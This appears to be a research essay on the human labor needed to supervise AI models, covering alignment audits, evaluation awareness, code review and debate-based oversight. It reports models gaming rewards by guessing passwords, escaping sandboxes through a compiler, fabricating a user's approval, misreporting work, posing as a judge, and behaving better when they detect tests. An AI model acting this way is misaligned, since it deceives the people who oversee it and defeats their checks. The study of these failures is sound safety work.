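People design the tasks, and a badly designed task makes the result meaningless. Anthropic built its hacking tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them when nothing blocked them. Otherwise, a failed attack might only have shown that the model lacked the skill. Tasks also need maintenance. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked with its new sandbox, added seven, and replaced the model that checks for cheating. For harmful conversations on other subjects, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's goals and tactics, and a Claude model plays the user.

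Red-team totals leave out some of this design work. To prepare for models that could help experts create new biological threats, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. At eight hours a day, that is 400 hours of scarce expertise, more than five times the hours Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. They discussed which dangers to test for and which safeguards to add, so their work may help with several later models.

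People also judge how serious a failure is. Software can establish that a program ran or a file was copied, but a person has to decide whether the model's contribution gave an attacker anything new. OpenAI has automated part of this judgment. It first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks something its policy forbids, then runs the jailbreak on a standard set of hacking tasks to see whether the model still performs well. For Astra, none of the four private firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

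Finding a kind of failure that no existing attacker looks for seems to be the hardest work to automate. AISI combines manual and automated methods with probing by cybersecurity experts, and its results on GPT-5.6 suggest that this combination can find what a large automated search misses. The results don't show how much people contributed, since AISI also had its own software and privileged information.

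Much of this work has to be repeated for each model. Both companies now use classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and these have to be trained separately for each model, so a test of one version is only partial evidence about the next. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. At that pace, even a fixed number of hours per release adds up to a lot of testing per year. The work also continues between releases, and OpenAI keeps a response team available around the clock for jailbreaks found after launch.

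## Human review in alignment audits and whether results have improved

An alignment audit is broader than red-teaming, which attacks a model's safeguards. It also covers ordinary tasks and looks for lying, cheating, sabotage and other behavior the developer didn't want. Models now do most of this work, so an audit takes few human hours for the amount of behavior it covers. But the number of hours means little unless audit scores can be compared across models.

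### How an audit works

Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, roughly as follows:

1. People write short descriptions of situations to test. The list had about 2,100, most of them handwritten. Some tempt the model to misbehave when the stakes are high, while others are routine requests or attempts at misuse.
2. An investigator model turns a description into a simulation. It writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also give the model real software on an isolated computer, sometimes with a copy of Anthropic's own code. If a conversation leads nowhere, the investigator can rewind it and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.
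3. A judge model reads the session and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving the user or getting around a required approval.
4. Anthropic averages the scores over about 4,100 sessions and compares them with those of earlier models.
5. Experts read some of the transcripts themselves.

The judge scores nearly every session on every quality, so it even checks a conversation about personal finance for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend heavily on which situations are on the list, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Claude Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a version of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards.

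### Human and automated effort

The audit is one part of a larger alignment assessment. Anthropic reports that, for the whole assessment, the team generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, experts read hundreds of transcripts, and models helped review many more. The assessment took "many person-days of expert time".

| Job | Done by models | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up tests | built each simulation and played the user | wrote most of the 2,100 scenario descriptions |
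| Reading test transcripts | scored all 4,100 or so audit sessions | read hundreds of transcripts from across the assessment |
| Checking training episodes | screened episodes throughout training | found tasks that rewarded guessing passwords |
| Checking the written assessment | compared a draft with internal discussions | answered the model's objections |

Hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands is between 0.2 and 5 percent. If the experts read 500 transcripts at half an hour each, that took 250 hours, or about 31 working days, which is about 0.2 percent of the estimated labeling time for Llama 2. Writing the scenarios may well have taken longer than reading the results. Writing 2,100 descriptions at an hour each would take more than 260 working days, though Anthropic can reuse them for later models.

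The number of scenarios is growing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's method, gives 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 handwritten scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both numbers had risen by about 80 percent by September, five months later. At METR's long-run pace, the time horizon would have grown by about 60 percent in that time, which gives the number of scenarios an elasticity of roughly 1.3 with respect to capability. If capability was advancing twice as fast, the elasticity was about 0.6. These estimates measure growth in scenarios, not in hours of human work. Anthropic calls the September list "largely" handwritten, so models may now be writing some of it.

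OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and that a model has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Monitoring on that scale has to be mostly automated, but people still have to decide what a failed evaluation means.

METR (2026) also examined Mythos 5.1 before release, with 10 business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. But it was assessing the model's skill at AI research, so this work counts as capability testing.

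### Reviewing the training data

An audit tests the finished model. Anthropic also looks for unwanted behavior during training, where people reading transcripts made the most important discovery.

Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, reviewers noticed that some tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen opened on a login page without giving the model a password. A model could get past the page and earn the reward by guessing "admin123" or creating a new access key. Anthropic then tested for this habit on computers that had not had this fault during training. All the Claude models guessed passwords whenever they reached a login page, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic than guessing in about 20 percent of runs.

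Anthropic then audited every environment of this type. About half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. The company excluded these from future training runs until it could improve them, but it had already trained Mythos 5.1 on them.

The environments had passed an earlier check, but Anthropic had run it with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the exploits, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests. Supervision labor can therefore grow with capability even if nobody builds anything new, since each stronger model may find flaws that its predecessors missed. Some of that rechecking can be automated. Anthropic found that weaker models discover more of the exploits in advance when given much more computing time and better instructions.

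The automated screening of training episodes also gives the best like-for-like comparison between models, because the same judge model graded all of them, partly on the same environments. In the shared environments, Claude Opus 4.6 misreported its own work in 0.59 percent of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18 percent. In a large group of coding environments, earlier models cheated successfully in 0.12 to 0.44 percent of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06 percent. Attempts were far more common. All the recent models tried to find answers outside the task materials in 20 to 28 percent of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

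Reusing old environments to keep results comparable can make a new model look better than it is. Mythos 5.1 never misused credentials in the environments that the earliest models had also trained on, but it misused them or tried to in 0.43 percent of episodes across its full training mix, which included newer tasks.

### Scores across Claude releases

Anthropic's audit scores have mostly improved over 2026, but not with every release.

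| Model | Release | Result on the audit at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | better than earlier models on nearly all safety measures |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | between June and September 2026 | best so far, ahead of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

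On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos 5 is the weakest of the last three models and Mythos 5.1 the strongest, although the gaps are small. Mythos 5 behaved worst, Mythos 5.1 was second best, and the model between them in capability behaved best. Behavior therefore did not consistently improve or worsen as capability increased.

The overall score combines changes in opposite directions. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to help users do harm, more easily convinced by people who claimed without proof to have permission, and slightly more inclined to bypass a human approval step. But it ignored explicit instructions less often and was less likely to invent things that weren't in its files. A company whose agents handle sensitive approvals might prefer Opus 5, while one that mainly wants accurate reports of finished work might prefer Mythos 5.1.

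The score also applies to the model without the filters that customers get. With the filters on, as in Fable 5.1, the model scored slightly worse on alignment. The filters pass some requests to older models, which answered some that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Comparisons within one card are fairly sound because Anthropic puts every model through the same scenarios, but comparisons between cards are much weaker because the audit has changed. *Section 4a*, another unofficial summary, describes a major upgrade to the audit for Mythos Preview, which gave the audited models real software to work with for the first time. By September, Anthropic had nearly doubled the list of scenarios, added measures of sandbox escapes, and made Mythos 5 the judge. Mythos Preview did slightly better than Mythos 5 on one version of the audit, and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on another, so the published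 rankings don't show whether Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.1 is better aligned.

Mythos 5 graded both itself and its successors. Model graders can favor their own answers, which would have helped Mythos 5, but it still scored worse than Mythos 5.1. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is therefore probably real, at least for the behavior the audit covers.

An average can also hide a serious problem in one area. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. In its own audit, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8.

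### OpenAI's results

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model when it introduced it in September 2026, partly because of the results of a new test. The test, prompted by an incident involving Hugging Face, checks whether a model stays within its assigned target when a task is very hard or impossible. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

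A fall from 48 percent to zero is a large improvement on that test, but a developer that builds a test around a known failure usually also works to fix that failure. Six days after launch, OpenAI updated the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how this test related to the training. OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

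The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI's tests can evidently still detect worse behavior, and the company was willing to act on the result.

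The case also shows that launch scores are a biased sample, because they cover only the models that developers chose to release. Behavior will therefore look steadier from one release to the next than it was across all the models they trained. The human work of testing GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the effort needed to produce an acceptable successor, but a count of hours for that successor alone would leave it out.

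The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with mixed results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

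### When models recognize the test

An audit predicts ordinary behavior only if the model acts the same way when it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in a share q of the sessions. Then

measured misbehavior = q × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − q) × rate when it doesn't

If the model behaves better under suspicion, the audit will understate the problem, and it will understate it more as q rises.

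Anthropic estimates something close to q by having an investigator model review each audit transcript with tools for reading the audited model's internal activity. A judge then scores whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share of such transcripts at 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. *Evaluation Awareness* gives about 29 percent for Mythos Preview, but that figure includes transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. An equally strict definition would probably have given a lower figure for Mythos Preview, and so a larger increase since April.

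cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects a choice without reporting whether the choice gets better or worse, or by how much. A small outside experiment gives some idea of what the effect could be. In a staged task that tempted models to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the instructions stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted, with a fall from 57 to 53 percent.

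With Fable 5.2's rates in the formula, an audit of a model whose true rate of misbehavior outside tests was 34 percent would measure 25 percent if q were 32 percent, and 22 percent if q were 43 percent. The score would improve by more than a tenth without any change in how the model behaves when it thinks the work is real. This is only an illustration, since peralice calls the result tentative and a blunt announcement may affect a model more than its own suspicions do. Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Fable 5.1, which could be genuine progress.

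Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's models. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found it so aware of being tested that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, as Transformer reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

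Early in reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 was already reasoning about a grader in most of the long coding tasks, although the instructions didn't mention one. In the environments meant to teach good behavior, the rate was about 5 percent by the end. Anthropic considers this lower rate more worrying because awareness of alignment graders could undermine oversight.

Capability scores can also be unreliable. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but in some cases it worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. An elasticity calculated from such results could be wrong because of errors in both the capability and alignment measures.

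### What the internal audits missed

Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators also caught a milder case, in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The model could send code to a compiler on another computer, and in one of thousands of trials it wrote code that fetched forbidden files when the compiler ran. The outside partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5, an earlier model, had done the same thing, which had gone unnoticed until then.

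Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models catches some rare cases. In one, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before it could delete a job to free up computing power. It made up a quotation in which the user told it to go ahead.

The audit has little coverage of very long tasks and groups of cooperating models, and most of its conversations are in English. These gaps matter more each year because developers increasingly sell models for long, shared work, which is also expensive to check. In September, Anthropic had some scenarios with impossible tasks but wanted many more, because models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox when they have no permitted way to finish a task. According to an outline by Mowshowitz, the November card for Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on impossible tasks and sandbox escapes, so the company seems to be working on that gap.

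Before publishing the September assessment, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but objected that its list of blind spots didn't mention how thinly the audit covered some rare, serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure such behaviors well. That is plausible, since a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions has only a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once in an audit of 4,100.

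### Efficiency or too little inspection

Having people read a few hundred transcripts could be enough if the judge model reliably picks out the ones that matter. No team of readers could score 4,100 sessions on dozens of qualities for every model Anthropic wants to compare, so the automated audit surely finds things that experts would miss in the same number of hours.

But several of the most important findings came from people who looked closely. Reviewers noticed the login tasks by reading transcripts. A quick look can easily mislead, as peralice found with Fable 5.2. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, and after skimming them, peralice took these for false alarms. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed what its code did.

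So far, Anthropic appears to inspect familiar kinds of behavior efficiently but new kinds too little. In the faulty computer-use environments, the cybersecurity incidents and the compiler exploit, models did things that earlier tests weren't designed to catch. More automated sessions of the existing type would probably not have found these behaviors.

Experts could estimate how much the judge misses by reading 300 randomly chosen sessions that it had passed, enough to detect a miss rate of about 1 percent. At half an hour per session, this would add a modest 150 hours of reading.

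Comparing independent searches would help to estimate the problems that everyone has missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake:

estimated total = (found by the developer × found by outsiders) / found by both

If a developer's audit finds 20 distinct problems, an outside team finds 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The two teams have found 25, so an estimated 15 remain. The true total is probably higher, because problems that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. If the lists don't overlap, as with the recent incidents that only outsiders caught, this method gives no upper limit.

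## Whether checking stays affordable as models surpass their checkers

If each audit session of a later model takes a full working day to review, reviewing 300 of them will take 2,400 hours instead of 150. Longer work is one reason to expect more labor per judgment. Another is that harder subjects need reviewers who are harder to find, although this matters less if most labeling depends more on sound judgment than on superior expertise. A third is that as models stop making obvious mistakes, reviewers have to look for errors that are easy to miss.

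### A model of checking costs

Suppose that for a task that would take a skilled person T hours,

hours per check = a × T^b

The number a is the time it takes to check a one-hour task, and b determines how quickly that time grows as tasks get longer. If b is 1, checking takes the same fraction of the work time for tasks of any length. A b below 1 means reviewers can skip more of a longer task, for example by running a finished program instead of reading it. A b above 1 means the parts of the work interact, so reviewers have to compare each part with many others. Fully automatic scoring would bring b for human hours close to 0, but METR found that it misses some problems.

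If models do N tasks and people check a share s of them, then

total hours = N × s × a × T^b

The table assumes 10,000 tasks and 15 minutes to check a one-hour task.

| b | Hours to check 10% of one-hour tasks | 10% of 8-hour tasks | 10% of 64-hour tasks | Share of 64-hour tasks that 250 hours would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 710 | 2,000 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 250 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 0.16% |
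| 1.3 | 250 | 3,700 | 56,000 | 0.04% |

At b = 1, going from one-hour to 64-hour tasks raises total supervision time from 250 hours to 16,000. The developer can keep it at about 250 hours by checking only 16 tasks instead of 1,000. But if one task in 1,000 contains a serious failure, a sample of 1,000 will include one on average, while a sample of 16 has only about a 1 in 64 chance of including any. Supervision hours would not rise with the time horizon (an elasticity of zero), but the developer could no longer tell whether alignment had stayed the same.

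Reviewers also overlook some failures in the work they do check:

expected hours to find one failure = a × T^b / (f × d)

Here f is the share of tasks with a failure and d is the chance that a reviewer notices it. At b = 1, an eight-hour task takes two hours to check. With one failure per 1,000 tasks and reviewers who notice half of them, finding one failure takes 4,000 hours of checking. Two reviewers who miss failures independently would together notice three quarters of them. If both overlook the same kind of error, the second reviewer adds hours without finding more failures.

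### How long people take to check long work

*GDPval* (2025) describes a test in which experts compared unlabeled work by people and models on professional tasks. Each comparison took over an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the test's figures to estimate how much time professionals would save by letting a model write the first draft. An expert takes 404 minutes to do the average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, so even a model that answered instantly could make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast. If the expert accepts only the 39 percent of GPT-5's drafts that graders preferred to an expert's work, and redoes the rest, the speedup is 12 percent.

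A single average isn't enough to estimate b. Reviewing a 40-hour task would take about 11 hours if b is 1, but 4.4 hours if b is 0.5. Distinguishing between these values would require review times for tasks of many lengths.

An automated grader agreed with GDPval's experts 66 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other (71 percent). A developer could probably use it for many routine comparisons. But the experts' disagreement suggests that even an hour of expert time often doesn't settle which piece of work is better.

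Evaluating models on long tasks can also require people to do the same tasks, as when METR measures time horizons. The cost rises in proportion to task length. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would cost $36,000 at $90 an hour. Even then, the comparison with models may not be useful. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its participants' success rates because they had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

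A newer METR measure compares the returns from spending money on people and on AI agents. For this measure, METR used an existing public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the human cost at about $2,500 for each one-percent speedup. Using the contest's records saves METR from hiring people to repeat the work, but few long tasks have such records.

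More time doesn't always produce better judgments. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning AI models wrote in response to harmful requests and predicted, in 60 cases, whether the model's final answer would be safe. Some also received 100 solved examples, which one student thought would take 20 hours to study fully. Those students did worse than the ones without examples. In interviews afterward, students described relying on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning.

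A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, learned from the same 100 examples and did better than the students. In larger tests, its accuracy held steady as the reasoning got longer. The comparison with people was small, and a real reviewer could often read the final answer instead. Still, a tool that needs only 100 labels and stays accurate on longer reasoning could keep b low.

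### Code written faster than people can review it

Ordinary software development offers the best evidence of what organizations do when output outgrows review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

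In the model's terms, the company lowered s without reducing the human work. Because so many more changes came in, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the reduced review caused no obvious harm. But He and colleagues warn that this measure doesn't capture defects, incidents or hard-to-maintain code. The flat rate is even less reassuring about alignment, where the worst failures may go unnoticed for a long time.

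*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had written the code. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who submitted them. Individual contributors' habits therefore seem to matter more than whether AI wrote a change.

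AI can speed up the reviewers too. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23 percent. A saving like this lowers a but not b. If b is 1, the saving disappears once tasks grow 30 percent longer, which takes less than three months at METR's long-run pace.

Reviewers also have to check the AI assistant. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume, but it can't rule out that AI review helps, because the teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt it.

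### Why debate could make checking cheap

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models whose work they can't check unaided. Debate is the best studied of these methods. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Their mathematical argument treats the judge as a computer that can do only a modest amount of work. With one model, this judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to verify, just as someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one. With two models that take turns and play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take astronomically long. This works because each debater keeps narrowing the dispute to the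 part of the other's argument that is wrong, until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and his coauthors call this an analogy and don't expect real learning algorithms to solve every such problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. One of their methods works like this:

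1. Alice writes out every step of a long calculation, say a million steps.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or gives the number of a step he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes about 20 bits (binary digits), and then reads three more bits to check the step against its two inputs.

In general,

bits the judge reads ≤ log2(number of steps) + 3

Checking a million steps requires reading about 23 bits, and checking eight million requires about 26. Eight times as much work therefore takes only 13 percent more reading, an elasticity of about 0.06. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that logarithmic growth in reading is enough for every problem debate can efficiently settle. They also prove that the amount of reading can't stay constant if the answer depends on every part of the input.

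The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the wrong step if there is one. Real critics may suspect that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, a problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve with different rules. The proof also requires a question with an exact answer and a judge who never makes a mistake. Checking one step of a calculation is much easier than deciding whether an agent was honest with its user. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much human attention debates about values would need.

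Some newer theoretical work counts human judgments directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats each human judgment as a question that can be asked during the debate, and looks for rules that require few such questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check. Even a low error rate matters if a verdict depends on many judgments. If each of 20 judgments is correct 95 percent of the time, all 20 will be correct only 36 percent of the time. Deciding each judgment by a majority vote of three people would raise this to 86 percent with three times the labor, but only if they make their mistakes independently.

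### Debates and critics in practice

Experiments with people show that debate has a modest benefit. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and collected 507 decisions across five experiments. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words, so a debate took only a few minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but it did not improve when participants heard from a single model that argued for one of the answers.

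After a debate, people were still wrong more than two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed. Combining several people's votes, with some counting more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but each question then takes several people's time.

Replacing the people with weaker models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because the questions concern published facts that the models had already learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how debate helps uninformed people than of who should do the judging.

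A model critic is a simpler aid than a debate, because the reviewer reads only a list of objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented some flaws. One of those studies found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but are also better critics. The first effect adds to the work of checking, and the second reduces it.

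In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. One critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. If the same is true of human reviewers, a critic could save them a lot of reading, but they would still need time to check what it tells them, and reviewers whose workload has doubled may not have that time.

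Debate could save more labor in training, where a model can act as judge and nobody has to read each debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained text posing as the judge or a critic. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

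Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when software checked the answers. The critic's gain was small, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters for tasks that have no answer key, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to cheat too. In early trials, its objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. People did no judging during training, but they had to discover the cheating and find rules that prevented it. Developers need to do this work only once if the same rules work for stronger models. But if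 every new model finds its own way to cheat, they will have to repeat the work each time, without the answer keys that made the cheating easy to measure here.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together, rather than compete, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This removes the incentive to win by persuasion, but presumably works only if the models cooperate honestly.

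### Weak supervisors and widening gaps

People may be able to supervise a stronger model even if some of their labels are wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, but not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical analysis, weak labels can bring out what the stronger model already learned in pretraining, so the labels don't have to contain all of it.

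If this worked for human supervisors, they could go on labeling tasks they understand, and the time per label would not have to rise as models became more capable. The main danger is consistent error. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels can derail learning when new tasks differ from the ones the supervisor knows, and proposes learning which labels to trust. Researchers can measure how well such methods work only where they have correct labels, which will be scarce for tasks beyond human ability.

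Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight fares as the gap in capability grows. They had models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) / 400))

They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to work, so four links that each succeed 95 percent of the time all succeed only 81 percent of the time. The table gives the estimated success rates for the best number of links when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general capability.

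| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the deceiver in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than guessing, and all the rates fall as the gap between model and checker widens. A chain like this could keep human hours constant, since people would have to check only the first model, but on these estimates it would usually fail.

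No people took part, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues also found that in every game except backdoor code, greater general capability improved guards more than their opponents. If that also holds for real work, developers could choose forms of oversight that get easier as both sides improve. Looking for hidden flaws in code would not get easier, but developers can hardly avoid it.

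### Whether computing power can replace human labels

Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, argues that faster computers can never remove the need for human input. Suppose people have labeled a small set of examples and left a much larger set unlabeled. A developer could try every possible labeling of the large set, train a model on each, and keep the labeling whose model does best on the small set. With two possible labels per example, n examples have 2^n labelings, so 100 examples would take a computer that completed a trillion training runs per second about 40 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more examples in the same time. Makrehchi concludes that models can serve as "label amplifiers", which extend a small core of human labels to far more data, but that they still need that core.

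The size of the search is weak evidence for this conclusion, because developers don't search blindly. A pretrained model can already make good guesses, as GPT-5.2 did with the TikTok comments. Makrehchi accepts that such prior knowledge makes the problem manageable, so the calculation rules out only blind search, which nobody would use.

A better argument for the human core holds even with unlimited computing power. Suppose people have labeled 20 examples and left 100 unlabeled. A model can answer the 20 in only about a million ways, but the 100 have about 10^30 possible labelings. Enormous numbers of those labelings must therefore produce models that give identical answers on the 20 examples, and the search can't determine which labeling people would have chosen. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the search lacks information about what people want.

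But that information doesn't always have to come from new human work. Makrehchi allows for "human-grade" input, which could include judgments from a model that has already learned what people want. Makrehchi's argument also doesn't establish how large the core is. Human hours can stay flat if one set of principles and a few thousand test labels are enough for every later model. They could rise faster than capability if each new domain needs its own core and each label takes longer as tasks grow.
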